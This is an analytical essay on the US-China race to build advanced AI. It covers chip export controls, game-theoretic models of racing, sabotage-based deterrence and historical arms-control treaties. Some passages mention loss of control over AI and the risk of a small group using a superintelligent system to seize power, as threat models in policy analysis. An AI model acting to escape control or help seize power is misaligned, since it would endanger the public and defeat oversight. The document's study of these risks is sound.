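Each country can make its promises more believable by giving the other a way to punish it for breaking them. China's control of rare earths already does this to some extent, because Washington risks a shortage of magnets if it breaks a promise about chips. Washington could also agree to compensate Chinese buyers whenever it withdrew a licence, but members of Congress are seeking more control over chip licences, and few would vote to pay Chinese companies for lost supplies.

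Third parties can offer only limited help. The United States and China can both veto UN Security Council decisions, and neither would let a foreign court overrule it on national security. Patell and Guest point to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, but China and Russia refused to recognise the result. A neutral country could still hold chips or money in escrow if both governments trusted it to resist pressure from the other.

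Small steps are easier, and the two governments already use them. They have extended their trade truce by about two months, and Beijing has let in small lots of H200s under case-by-case licences, as James reported. A shipment of 10,000 chips adds about half a per cent to China's compute, so neither side loses much if the other breaks its word. Chips already delivered can't be recalled, but either government can stop the next shipment. However, small shipments also bring small benefits, and they offer no protection against a sudden breakthrough in AI.

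Repeated dealing makes promises easier to believe when future trade is worth more than the gain from cheating today. Nvidia's licensed chip sales to China were small even before they stopped, so Washington has little future trade in these chips to lose. The minerals truce gives both sides more reason to keep their promises, because each can hurt the other again at the next deadline.

Repeated dealings can't make promises believable when breaking one could give a country a decisive lead. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can deter a betrayal by threatening to punish it later, because the victim would be dead. Similarly, a country that expected AI to give its rival a decisive lead could not count on a chance to retaliate.

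Another remedy in Fearon's article is for the rising country to limit or share the source of its new strength. When European powers gained territory, for example, they sometimes let their rivals gain some too. In AI, the leader could share its technology or slow its own progress to avoid gaining a decisive advantage. Its rival would then have less need to trust its intentions, but the leader would give up part of the lead it had been racing for.

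## Is the race to build advanced AI a prisoner's dilemma?

A country that slowed down to reassure its rival would take a risk, because the rival might not slow down too. People who think a race is unavoidable often call it a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country would race even if it fully trusted the other to hold back. Others think the race is a *coordination game*, in which each country would hold back if it expected the other to do the same, so enough trust would prevent the race. Neither game is zero-sum, since both countries would rather hold back together than race each other.

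### One model, two games

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, built a model for RAND that can be either game. Two countries each decide whether to develop AI at a baseline pace or to accelerate by moving resources away from safety. They choose once, without knowing the other's choice, and one of them is certain to build advanced AI first. Four numbers determine the payoffs:

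- A is the value to the country that builds it first.
- B is the value to the other country, which can still adopt the technology.
- c is the harm that each country suffers if either accelerates, for example through an accident, misuse or a war.
- x is the chance that a country at the baseline pace beats one that accelerates. It is less than one-half.

Two countries that choose the same pace have equal chances of winning. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance from 0.5 to 1 − x, a gain worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), but it also causes the harm c. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when that gain is greater than c, and a coordination game when it is smaller.

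Suppose A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3. Accelerating alone is then worth 0.2 × 80 = 16, before counting the harm. With c = 10, the payoffs are as follows, with the American payoff first:

| c = 10 | China: baseline | China: accelerate |
|---|---|---|
| **US: baseline** | 60, 60 | 34, 66 |
| **US: accelerate** | 66, 34 | 50, 50 |

The United States does better by accelerating, whatever China does. Its payoff is 66 instead of 60 if China stays at the baseline pace, and 50 instead of 34 if China accelerates. China faces the same choice, so both accelerate and each gets 50, although each would have gotten 60 if both had stayed at the baseline pace.

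With c = 25, the harm outweighs the gain of 16:

| c = 25 | China: baseline | China: accelerate |
|---|---|---|
| **US: baseline** | 60, 60 | 19, 51 |
| **US: accelerate** | 51, 19 | 35, 35 |

If the United States expects China to hold back, it now prefers to hold back too, because it gets 60 instead of 51. But if it expects China to accelerate, it should also accelerate, because 35 is better than 19. The game has two Nash equilibria, one in which both countries hold back and one in which both accelerate.

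The countries still need a lot of trust to reach the better outcome. Holding back gains a country 9 if its rival also holds back, but loses it 16 if the rival accelerates. It is therefore worthwhile only if the rival is more than 64 per cent likely to hold back. This threshold is 16/c for any c above 16, so it falls to 32 per cent when c = 50.

Fear of disaster helps prevent a race only if both governments share it. If Washington puts c at 25 and Beijing puts it at 10, Beijing will accelerate regardless of what it expects Washington to do. If Washington knows how Beijing sees the risk, it will accelerate too. Abraham and colleagues assume that the two governments agree about the risks, and note that the game would change if they didn't.

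Sharing the benefits of AI would also reduce the temptation to race. If the second country got 60 instead of 20, accelerating alone would be worth only 0.2 × 40 = 8. That is less than a harm of 10, so the prisoner's dilemma would become a coordination game.

Wanting to win the prize may speed up an AI race more than ignoring the danger to others does. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled three companies that develop AI much faster than they would under a common rule, both because each wants the prize and because each ignores the danger it creates for the others. If racing at full speed carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe, Gan attributes 65 per cent of the extra risk from racing to the contest for the prize. If the full-speed risk is 25 per cent, the share is 44 per cent. The model describes companies competing for customers, so its figures are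 only a rough guide to governments.

### Does a second racer add to the danger?

The RAND model has another assumption that matters as much as the size of c. One accelerating country causes all the harm, and a second adds none. Once China has accelerated, American restraint makes nobody safer, so the United States may as well accelerate too. But two reckless projects could easily be more dangerous than one, since either could go wrong. Abraham and colleagues leave that possibility for future work, but it's easy to try with the same prizes and chances of winning:

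| Harm if one accelerates | Harm if both accelerate | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | Prisoner's dilemma: both accelerate |
| 25 | 25 | Coordination game: both hold back or both accelerate |
| 10 | 30 | Chicken: one accelerates and the other holds back |
| 25 | 50 | Both hold back, whatever they expect of each other |

In a game of *chicken*, each player wants to do the opposite of the other, like two drivers heading towards each other who each want the other to swerve. With harms of 10 and 30, a country facing an accelerating rival gets 34 by holding back and 30 by accelerating. A country that convinced its rival it would never hold back could accelerate alone and get 66. Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic for advanced AI, but that conclusion depends on their assumption that the harm is the same whether one country accelerates or both do.

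In the last row of the table, neither country needs to trust the other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found a similar result in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, using a more detailed model of two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, and a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is moderate, they may either race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects the other to do. If it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

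In this model, only the more advanced firm creates danger, so a leader that pauses makes both firms safer as safety research catches up. Fudenberg and Koh also found that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest systems for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. They think their results might apply to the United States and China, although governments care about more than profits.

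### A race that lasts for years

Countries can change course as they see what their rivals do, so Abraham and colleagues also studied a race with many rounds. In each round, there is a probability *p* that nobody builds advanced AI. If nobody does, both countries earn a payoff from their progress so far. Each earns C if both stayed at the baseline pace and D if both accelerated, while a country that accelerated alone earns F.

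If each country has to keep its original choice until advanced AI arrives, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when

**((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F**

The left side is the net gain from accelerating alone, scaled down when advanced AI is likely to be many rounds away. With c = 10, the net gain is 16 − 10 = 6. If advanced AI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, the left side is 0.67, so restraint lasts if the baseline pace earns over 0.67 more per round than accelerating alone. It may earn more because it leaves more compute for paying customers. If the chance is 50 per cent, the baseline pace has to earn over 6 more per round.

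Cooperation is easier if each country can respond to cheating. Under a strategy called *grim trigger*, both hold back until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. This works when

**c + (p/(1 − p)) × (C − D) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D)**

If every choice earns the same in the meantime, the condition is c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B). With c = 10, cooperation lasts as long as the chance of advanced AI arriving in any one round is below 62.5 per cent. The same numbers produced a prisoner's dilemma when the countries chose only once. With repeated choices, a country that cheats benefits from its head start only if advanced AI arrives before its rival reacts. Otherwise it ends up in an ordinary race, with the harm that brings.

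A round is therefore the time a country needs to notice cheating and respond. If that takes a month, restraint could survive even when advanced AI is fairly close. But if a project could stay secret until it was finished, the threat to retaliate would be useless.

Earnings before advanced AI arrives can also undermine cooperation. Suppose both countries earn 1 more per round by racing, because faster development gives them better products, and advanced AI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving in each round. Racing then earns each country 19 extra on average during the wait, which outweighs a harm of 10. A long wait helps cooperation only if the countries don't lose too much by holding back.

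### Trust dilemmas and stag hunts

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept two assumptions that people often use to justify racing: that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and put their survival first. They argue that these assumptions make a race self-defeating because it could provoke a pre-emptive attack. They add that losing control of a system capable of defeating any army would be disastrous, and that the few people in charge of it could use it to take over their own country.

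If the dangers of racing are this large, each country prefers to hold back when the other does. Katzke and Futerman call this a *trust dilemma*, another name for a coordination game. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and its rival gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 per cent chance that the other will too.

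Another of their examples requires much more trust. The United States expects a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't, it expects a 20 per cent chance that China will, which it considers just as bad as losing control, so it builds. This is still a trust dilemma, because the United States would hold back if it were sure that China would too. But it would have to be at least 90 per cent sure. Knowing that the race is a trust dilemma is therefore little help in judging how hard it would be to avoid.

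Katzke and Futerman argue mainly that the prize and the danger grow together, whereas the RAND model treats them as independent. If the harm, c, is always the same fraction of the difference between first and second place, A − B, a bigger prize doesn't make a prisoner's dilemma any more likely. With x = 0.3, the race is a prisoner's dilemma only if c is less than a fifth of A − B. The argument is weaker if AI brings the leader great wealth without the power to destroy its rival, because the prize could then be large even if the danger was small.

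*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents the race as a prisoner's dilemma by applying the relative-gains formula to AI capability. Each country's payoff is its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Safety work slows progress, so each country does as little of it as possible. But a country with no rival would do the same, because safety work would still lower its capability and the payoff includes no benefit from safety. The paper's justification is that domination by a rival is an immediate threat, while losing control of AI is a later one. A government that took the later danger seriously would have a different payoff.

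Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, compare AI to the *stag hunt*, another coordination game, which comes from a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. In their comparison, the stag represents benefits that include the commercial gains from AI and avoiding dangerous mistakes, such as overestimating a threat and escalating. They point out that using an AI model does not use it up, and that anyone can run the models DeepSeek has released.

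That is a good reason to expect shared gains in science and business. It doesn't show that military competition is a stag hunt, because a missile defence is most valuable to a country whose rival doesn't have one. The stag hunt comparison also leaves out part of the temptation to race. A hunter who goes after a rabbit gets the same rabbit whatever the others do, but a country that races gains most when its rival holds back.

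### Sabotage

In the models so far, a country can only speed up or slow down. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, also lets the United States and China sabotage each other. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but if the countries choose only once, each sabotages the other in equilibrium. Adding "wonder weapons", pre-emptive strikes or repeated play makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible when Root includes shared risks that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control.

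Root agrees with Abraham and colleagues that fear of a shared disaster can make rivals cooperate. They differ on whether repeated rounds also encourage cooperation, perhaps because a country whose rival gains a wonder weapon could be unable to punish cheating in the next round.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose keeping the peace through the threat of sabotage. Their "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" is modelled on nuclear mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would disable the project with cyberattacks or, if necessary, by attacking its data centres. Each country would expect this and so would not try. In the RAND example with c = 10, a country gains 6 by racing alone, so an even chance of sabotage would deter it if successful sabotage left it more than 6 worse off than not racing. But rivals would need to tell a bid for dominance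 from ordinary progress, and an attack on a nuclear power's data centres could start a war. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes replacing threats of preventive war with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. This avoids threatening an attack, but it still requires a way to deal with a country that cheats.

### When a lead buys safety

American chip controls are meant to keep China behind. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, makes the best-known formal argument that a lead can make a race safer. In their model, each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster if the team wins. More safety means slower progress. The leader's advantage, Δ, is how much more safety it could choose than its rival and still tie.

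Suppose the leader chooses safety *s* and both teams know the size of its lead, Δ. To win, the follower must choose a safety level below *s* − Δ, so its chance of winning without a disaster is at most *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* measures the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 1, a team considers its rival's victory as bad as a disaster. The follower will reduce safety to win only if *s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), or equivalently *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or full safety if Δ is at least *e*.

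| Size of the lead (Δ) | Risk of disaster at e = 1 | Risk of disaster at e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 0% |

Doubling the lead has the same effect on the risk as halving the enmity. So if chip controls doubled both America's lead and the enmity between the two countries, the risk would stay the same.

The result assumes that the leader gives up speed for safety, that only the winner can cause a disaster, and that the teams know how far ahead or behind they are. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that such knowledge can increase the danger, because teams that know the race is close have more reason to neglect safety. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager (2024) studied how the risk in a race between countries depends on what they know about each other's capabilities and on how decisive an advantage is. This knowledge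 matters for chip controls because a country can't deliberately give up some of its lead for safety if it doesn't know it is ahead.

### What a lead does to the follower

A lead also changes the follower's choices. The RAND model treats the two countries as identical, but we can extend it to include a lead. In the earlier example, accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 70 per cent, which multiplies its odds by 7/3. Suppose it has the same effect on the odds when one country starts ahead:

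| American chance of winning at equal pace | American gain from accelerating alone | Chinese gain from accelerating alone | Who would start a race if c = 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 | 16 | both |
| 70% | 11.6 | 16 | both |
| 80% | 8.3 | 13.5 | only China |
| 90% | 4.4 | 8.5 | neither |

The gains do not subtract the harm, so a country starts a race only if its gain is above 10. At 80 per cent, the United States would be willing to hold back, but China would accelerate and the United States would then match it. Both are willing to hold back only when the lead is very wide, and even then each must trust the other. A moderate increase in the American lead may therefore leave the race just as dangerous, because China would then have reason to start it instead of the United States.

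Denying China chips could also make second place worse. A country short of compute benefits less from AI that another country invented, because it can't run that AI as widely. In the even race, if this reduced the value to China of coming second from 20 to 0, China's gain from accelerating alone would rise from 16 to 20. However, a severe shortage might leave China unable to accelerate much at all, so its incentive to race could rise or fall.

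Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe (2022) modelled a race to deploy a risky technology, in which countries learn more about it by waiting. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes their model as a combination of an arms race and a patent race. Waiting is difficult because a rival may go first. Suppose a country's AI has a 70 per cent chance of working safely now and a 90 per cent chance after another year of research. Success is worth 1, disaster 0, and seeing the rival go first 0.2. The country should wait only if the chance that its rival will go first during that year is below about 29 per cent.

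If chip controls slow China down, the United States has less reason to rush. But if China is close to finishing, a faster American programme gives China more reason to launch an unsafe system before it loses the chance. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found some evidence of this behaviour. Participants were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind, and they also responded to their opponents' latest moves. The experiment was highly simplified, so it is weak evidence of how governments would act.

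McKay Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) studied the price of compute using a model in which competitors divide their spending between safety and performance. When competitors are alike, a higher price for everyone makes development safer only if performance grows faster with spending than safety does. A large enough subsidy to one competitor can make a disaster very unlikely, because that competitor can stay ahead and still pay for safety. But subsidizing a competitor that is only slightly more productive or cautious than its rivals often makes a disaster more likely.

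American controls make compute scarcer only for China, which is somewhat like subsidising American companies. The results of Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager suggest that such controls are more likely to improve safety if American developers are already far more productive or much more careful than Chinese ones. They don't support the idea that every extra month of American lead makes the world safer.

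### How much time would chip controls buy?

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts numbers on the time a lead provides. In this scenario the follower is six months behind and gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from the leader's ideas. It has less to learn as it gets closer, so a leader that stopped completely would stay ahead for 12 months, twice the original gap. Gan then calculates how different policies would lengthen the pause and reduce the risk of catastrophe:

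| Policy | Longest pause that keeps the lead | Risk of catastrophe with that pause |
|---|---|---|
| No new restriction | 12.0 months | 29% |
| Halve the growth of the follower's research capacity | 13.4 months | 24% |
| Cut the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter | 13.5 months | 24% |
| Halve the rate at which the leader's ideas spread | 15.2 months | 18% |

Gan models hardware restrictions as the two limits on the follower's research, and better security for algorithms as slower spread of ideas. In the model, keeping ideas secret delays the follower more than restricting hardware does, because the follower relies heavily on the leader's ideas. If China relied mainly on its own research, chip controls would matter more. Gan doesn't model the cost or feasibility of these policies.

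The risks in the table follow from assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan starts from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a research group, in which racing at full speed carries a 75 per cent risk. The low figures also depend on the danger from both programmes ending when the first country finishes, for instance because it can use its AI to stop the other programme from causing a disaster. If the second programme stays dangerous until it also finishes, even a joint pause of two years leaves the risk at 79 per cent.

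Most of these models leave out the possibility that a lead large enough to make the leader feel safe could also provoke an attack. Katzke and Futerman argue that a rival will tolerate a race for superintelligence only if it doesn't understand the stakes, doesn't know about the project, or thinks it can win. A rival that sees a wide lead will no longer think it can win. Sarah Kreps is less worried about speed. In her essay for a volume written with colleagues, she argues that faster development could make relations between the powers more stable.

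### A comfortable lead or an equal truce?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, supports both chip controls and slower AI development. After DeepSeek's success, he told ChinaTalk that these positions are "not really opposed", because he worries about a race between an equally matched United States and China. Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026 he called for slower development to give safety research time to catch up. A country may not dare to slow down unless its lead is large enough that it would still finish first. Anthropic has also argued that democracies must lead in AI, and that their lead in compute depends partly on export controls. The company competes with Chinese developers, so it also has a commercial interest in the controls.

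Goldstein and Salib (2025) draw the opposite conclusion about an equal race in their Lawfare article *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish should run if the opponent starts ten miles away. But two runners who start level should agree to cancel the race, because neither can be confident of surviving it. Similarly, the closer the United States and China are in AI, the more each stands to gain from a truce.

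The RAND numbers support this if a truce gives both countries an equal chance of coming first. With c = 10, two evenly matched countries expect 50 from racing and 60 from a truce, so both prefer the truce. A country with a 90 per cent chance of winning expects 82 from racing and would refuse that truce. If both countries instead slowed down but kept their original chances, the leader would expect 92 instead of 82, and the follower 28 instead of 18. Goldstein and Salib favour a joint laboratory that would give both countries the most powerful AI at the same time, which is much easier for a country to accept if it isn't already ahead.

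They also argue that the early stages of a lead may be worth little. Being 5 per cent ahead might bring an extra 5 per cent of world income, they suggest, while being 10 per cent ahead might bring 20 per cent. The second step would then gain three times as much as the first, so level rivals would have the least reason to race. They would have the most reason to race if the winner takes everything, as in the footrace, because a small burst of speed matters most when the runners are close. Whether near-equality discourages racing therefore depends on whether AI resembles a winner-takes-all contest.

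If the benefits do grow faster as the lead widens, that is also a reason not to push China further behind. Suppose the follower loses whatever the leader gains. Cutting the gap from 10 per cent to 5 per cent would then help the follower as much as it hurt the leader. The stakes would be larger for both than if they were level and one could pull 5 per cent ahead, so both would have more reason to race.

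Even if an equal truce is more attractive, it may be harder to keep. In Gan's model of an agreement, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it secretly continues and succeeds, and 1 if the other country detects its project and the race resumes. A 32 per cent chance of detecting a secret project in time is enough to make cheating worse than pausing, on average. But both countries' computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret project that starts later can catch up faster. The follower needs 12 months to catch up if it starts at the beginning of the pause, and 5.7 months if it starts two years in. With Gan's assumed monitoring costs, both countries would still accept the agreement until about month 19.

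If the follower had as much compute as the leader and was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and if monitoring costs stayed the same, the agreement would fail from the start. This supports Amodei's concern about equal rivals, but equal stakes help the agreement last. If the leader expected 55 per cent of the control over AI after a failed agreement, instead of half, the agreement would last only until about month 11, because the follower would gain less from cooperating. In Gan's model, an agreement therefore lasts longer when computing power is unequal but stakes are fairly equal, a combination that chip controls alone are unlikely to produce.

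Amodei's case also depends on the United States using its lead to slow down. In Gan's scenario, the risk of catastrophe is 80 per cent when both countries race at full speed. If the Chinese programme disappeared and the United States kept racing, the risk would fall only to 75 per cent. A 12-month American pause would reduce it to 29 per cent, even if China kept racing. The exact numbers are speculative, but the large difference follows from assuming that most of the danger comes from the leader's own speed. If that assumption is right, denying China chips does little for safety unless it leads the United States to slow down.

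## When have rival powers limited the same technology together?

Rival powers have sometimes agreed to limit their own use of a dangerous technology. In 1922, for example, Britain, the United States and Japan agreed to pause battleship building for ten years. Under this kind of agreement, each country needs to know whether its rivals are also holding back. Rivals have also tried to keep a technology from other countries, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons. That requires each rival not to sell what the other refuses to.

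### The battleship treaty of 1922

After the First World War, the three largest naval powers were starting a shipbuilding race that none could comfortably afford. The Washington Naval Treaty allowed the United States and Britain about 525,000 tons of battleships each and Japan 315,000, with smaller quotas for France and Italy. The United States gained equality with the world's leading navy. Britain, deep in debt, avoided having to outbuild a richer country. Japan had been spending almost a third of its national budget on its fleet. It accepted the smallest share of the three partly because the Americans and British promised not to build new bases on most of their western Pacific islands.

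Rival powers monitored battleship construction through spies and newspapers, without inspecting shipyards. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain that this was enough because battleships were huge and took years to build in the open. The British Admiralty accepted that it would miss small excesses of tonnage but expected to notice large ones easily.

The limits reduced spending on large warships for more than a decade, while the powers went on competing in other weapons, such as aircraft. In 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty, which lapsed at the end of 1936. It ended less because of cheating than because Japan's leaders had become more aggressive and no longer accepted a battle fleet three-fifths the size of the American one.

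### The missile defence treaty of 1972

Missile defences can lead to an arms race even though they only shoot down incoming weapons. A country that fears its missiles won't get through will build more of them, so two rivals can both pay for defences and extra missiles and end up no safer. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two defended sites each, with up to 100 interceptors per site. Two years later they cut this to one site each.

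By signing the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, Moscow avoided a race against better American technology. President Nixon had trouble getting Congress to pay for missile defence, so he gave up a system he might never have been able to build. In a separate agreement, the Soviet Union agreed to freeze the number of its long-range missile launchers, which it had been building quickly. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) argues that the Nixon administration used the treaty to pursue disarmament, stability and advantage at once. A government can therefore sign a limit that benefits both sides and still hope to benefit more than its rival.

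Under the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each used satellites to monitor the other's compliance and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. Moscow admitted the violation in 1989 and later dismantled the radar. The treaty ended in June 2002, after the United States gave the required six months' notice. President George W. Bush wanted defences against countries such as North Korea and Iran, which had never been parties to the treaty.

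### The Soviet violation of the biological weapons ban

The Biological Weapons Convention, also signed in 1972, banned a whole class of weapons but did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The United States gave up little by signing the Biological Weapons Convention. It had ended its own programme in 1969, partly because it already had nuclear weapons and did not want poorer countries to acquire a cheap alternative. The Soviet Union got a treaty that bound its rival, then secretly expanded its own programme, much of it at Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on tainted meat. Western governments learned how large the programme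 was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the violation in 1992.

The Biological Weapons Convention is still in force but still has no inspections. Negotiators spent years drafting a system of visits to laboratories, but the United States rejected it in 2001. American officials said the visits would endanger biodefence work and company secrets without catching cheats.

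The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a critic of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to confront violators and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The convention partly fits this description, since the United States accused Moscow of violating it in the 1980s but remained a member. The Krasnoyarsk radar is a counterexample, because American pressure helped get it removed.

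### Keeping nuclear weapons from other countries

Under the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections of their civilian nuclear sites in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. Some scholars see the treaty as a bargain that benefits everyone, and others see it as a cartel that protects the powers that already had nuclear weapons.

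Coe and Vaynman's *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) combines the two views. The superpowers had to coerce some countries into compliance, which was feasible only because most complied voluntarily. They also had to collude, so that neither could exploit the other's efforts. Suppose a new nuclear power would leave each superpower worse off by 4 units. Washington can stop an ally from building a bomb by threatening it, which loses 1 unit of goodwill. But if Moscow then offers the offended ally protection, Washington also loses an alliance worth 6 units. The threat is worthwhile only if Moscow stays out, and Moscow faces the same problem with its own allies.

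Coe and Vaynman trace this cooperation to the superpowers' early experience of proliferation, which had disrupted their alliances. France built a bomb and became more independent of Washington, and China built one as it broke with Moscow. In Maddux (2017), *Article Review Forum 68*, the historian Leopoldo Nuti objects that this account neglects the wider Cold War. Nuti puts more weight on Soviet fears of a West German bomb and on the superpowers' ability by then to destroy each other, which pushed both to stabilise Europe. In *What History Can Teach*, Cameron supports the idea of a joint interest, arguing that the superpowers used arms control to contain challenges to their dominance.

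The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated most closely on nuclear exports. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The two superpowers and five other exporters then began meeting in London to agree on common conditions for nuclear sales, and became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Each exporter gained some assurance that a competitor would not win a contract by setting looser conditions, and both superpowers reduced the risk of facing new nuclear powers. International inspectors checked only the buyers, so the exporters relied on intelligence and on what they told one another. In 1977 the Soviet Union warned the United States that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test. American satellite images confirmed the preparations, and pressure from both superpowers and several other governments stopped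 the test.

Rivalry still weakened the superpowers' efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States set aside its objections to Pakistan's nuclear programme because it wanted Pakistan's help. *A subtle call to greatness*, a study of the 1995 decision to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely, argues that superpower competition had let some countries escape pressure, and that the United States could enforce the rules more firmly after the Soviet Union collapsed. If that is right, two rival powers may be worse at keeping a technology from others than one dominant power.

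The Nuclear Suppliers Group still exists, but Petrovics (2026) finds that nuclear cooperation among the United States, Russia and China has broken down in recent years, even though it remains in the interest of all three.

### Why inspections can prevent a deal

Arms races are expensive, so rivals should often be able to gain by limiting them. In their later paper, Coe and Vaynman ask why rivals so rarely do so. A country can open its bases and factories to inspectors, so fear of secret cheating can't fully explain it. But inspectors who see enough to verify a deal may also see enough to help their own side win a war. Coe and Vaynman call this the *transparency–security trade-off*.

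Their model involves a country that could cheat and another that checks on it. Leaving out the small effect of discounting, the first country complies if

**(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k**

S is the most a country can gain from the deal, compared with what it gets if the deal collapses. G is what it gains if a secret weapons programme succeeds, measured against the same baseline. λ is the programme's chance of succeeding in one period, k is its cost, and τ is the chance that the other country detects it before it succeeds. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, since the deal ends if the programme succeeds or is detected. With S = 10, G = 40, λ = 0.2 and k = 1, the right side is 7, so τ must be at least 62.5 per cent.

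Inspections can also reveal too much for a deal to work. Suppose that inspections good enough to give a 50 per cent chance of detecting cheating would reveal so much about the country's defences that its rival would do better by attacking. Then no level of inspection works, and the two countries keep arming although both would prefer a deal. In the model, a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed nothing else of military value, however tempting it was to cheat.

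Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it obstructed inspectors for years. Coe and Vaynman argue that the inspections threatened Saddam Hussein personally. Inspectors needed access to his palaces and to the agency that had hidden the weapons programmes and was also in charge of his security. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. American officials took Iraq's obstruction as a sign that it still had weapons to hide, before the United States invaded in 2003.

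Better procedures can sometimes raise the upper limit. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most secret factories. The 1987 treaty allowed much narrower access. At a missile factory, a sensor could detect whether a missile leaving the gate was of a banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. The Soviet leadership had also decided that its generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Changes like these might raise the limit in the example above from 50 to 80 per cent, and any chance of detection between 62.5 and 80 per cent would then support a deal.

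Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in 1985, between the failed talks and the successful ones. According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), a summary of Vaynman's recent book, the kind of political uncertainty that a new leader brings can make arms control possible.

### When civilian and military uses look alike

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) examines which technologies worsen the trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting secrets. It compares 24 weapon technologies by whether outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones, and by how widely the armed forces and the economy use each technology. A rival needs closer inspections when the uses look alike, and those inspections expose more secrets when the technology is widely used.

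| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles after 1970: the best prospects for limits | Warships, tanks and aircraft: limits with few or no inspections |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: limits with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970: almost no limits |

Satellites moved from the category most favorable to arms control to the least favorable. In the 1960s, American intelligence could usually tell a scientific satellite from one that might carry a bomb, and the superpowers agreed to ban nuclear weapons in orbit without requiring inspections. Later spacecraft could approach a satellite either to repair it or to destroy it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators wanted any ban on these weapons to cover the American space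 shuttle, and the Americans could not find an acceptable way to prove that it was not a weapon.

Of the five technologies in the worst category, only biotechnology was the subject of a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention. Vaynman and Volpe count the convention as support for their theory because compliance was impossible to verify. That description is fair, but a theory is hard to refute if the absence of a treaty and a flawed treaty both count as evidence for it.

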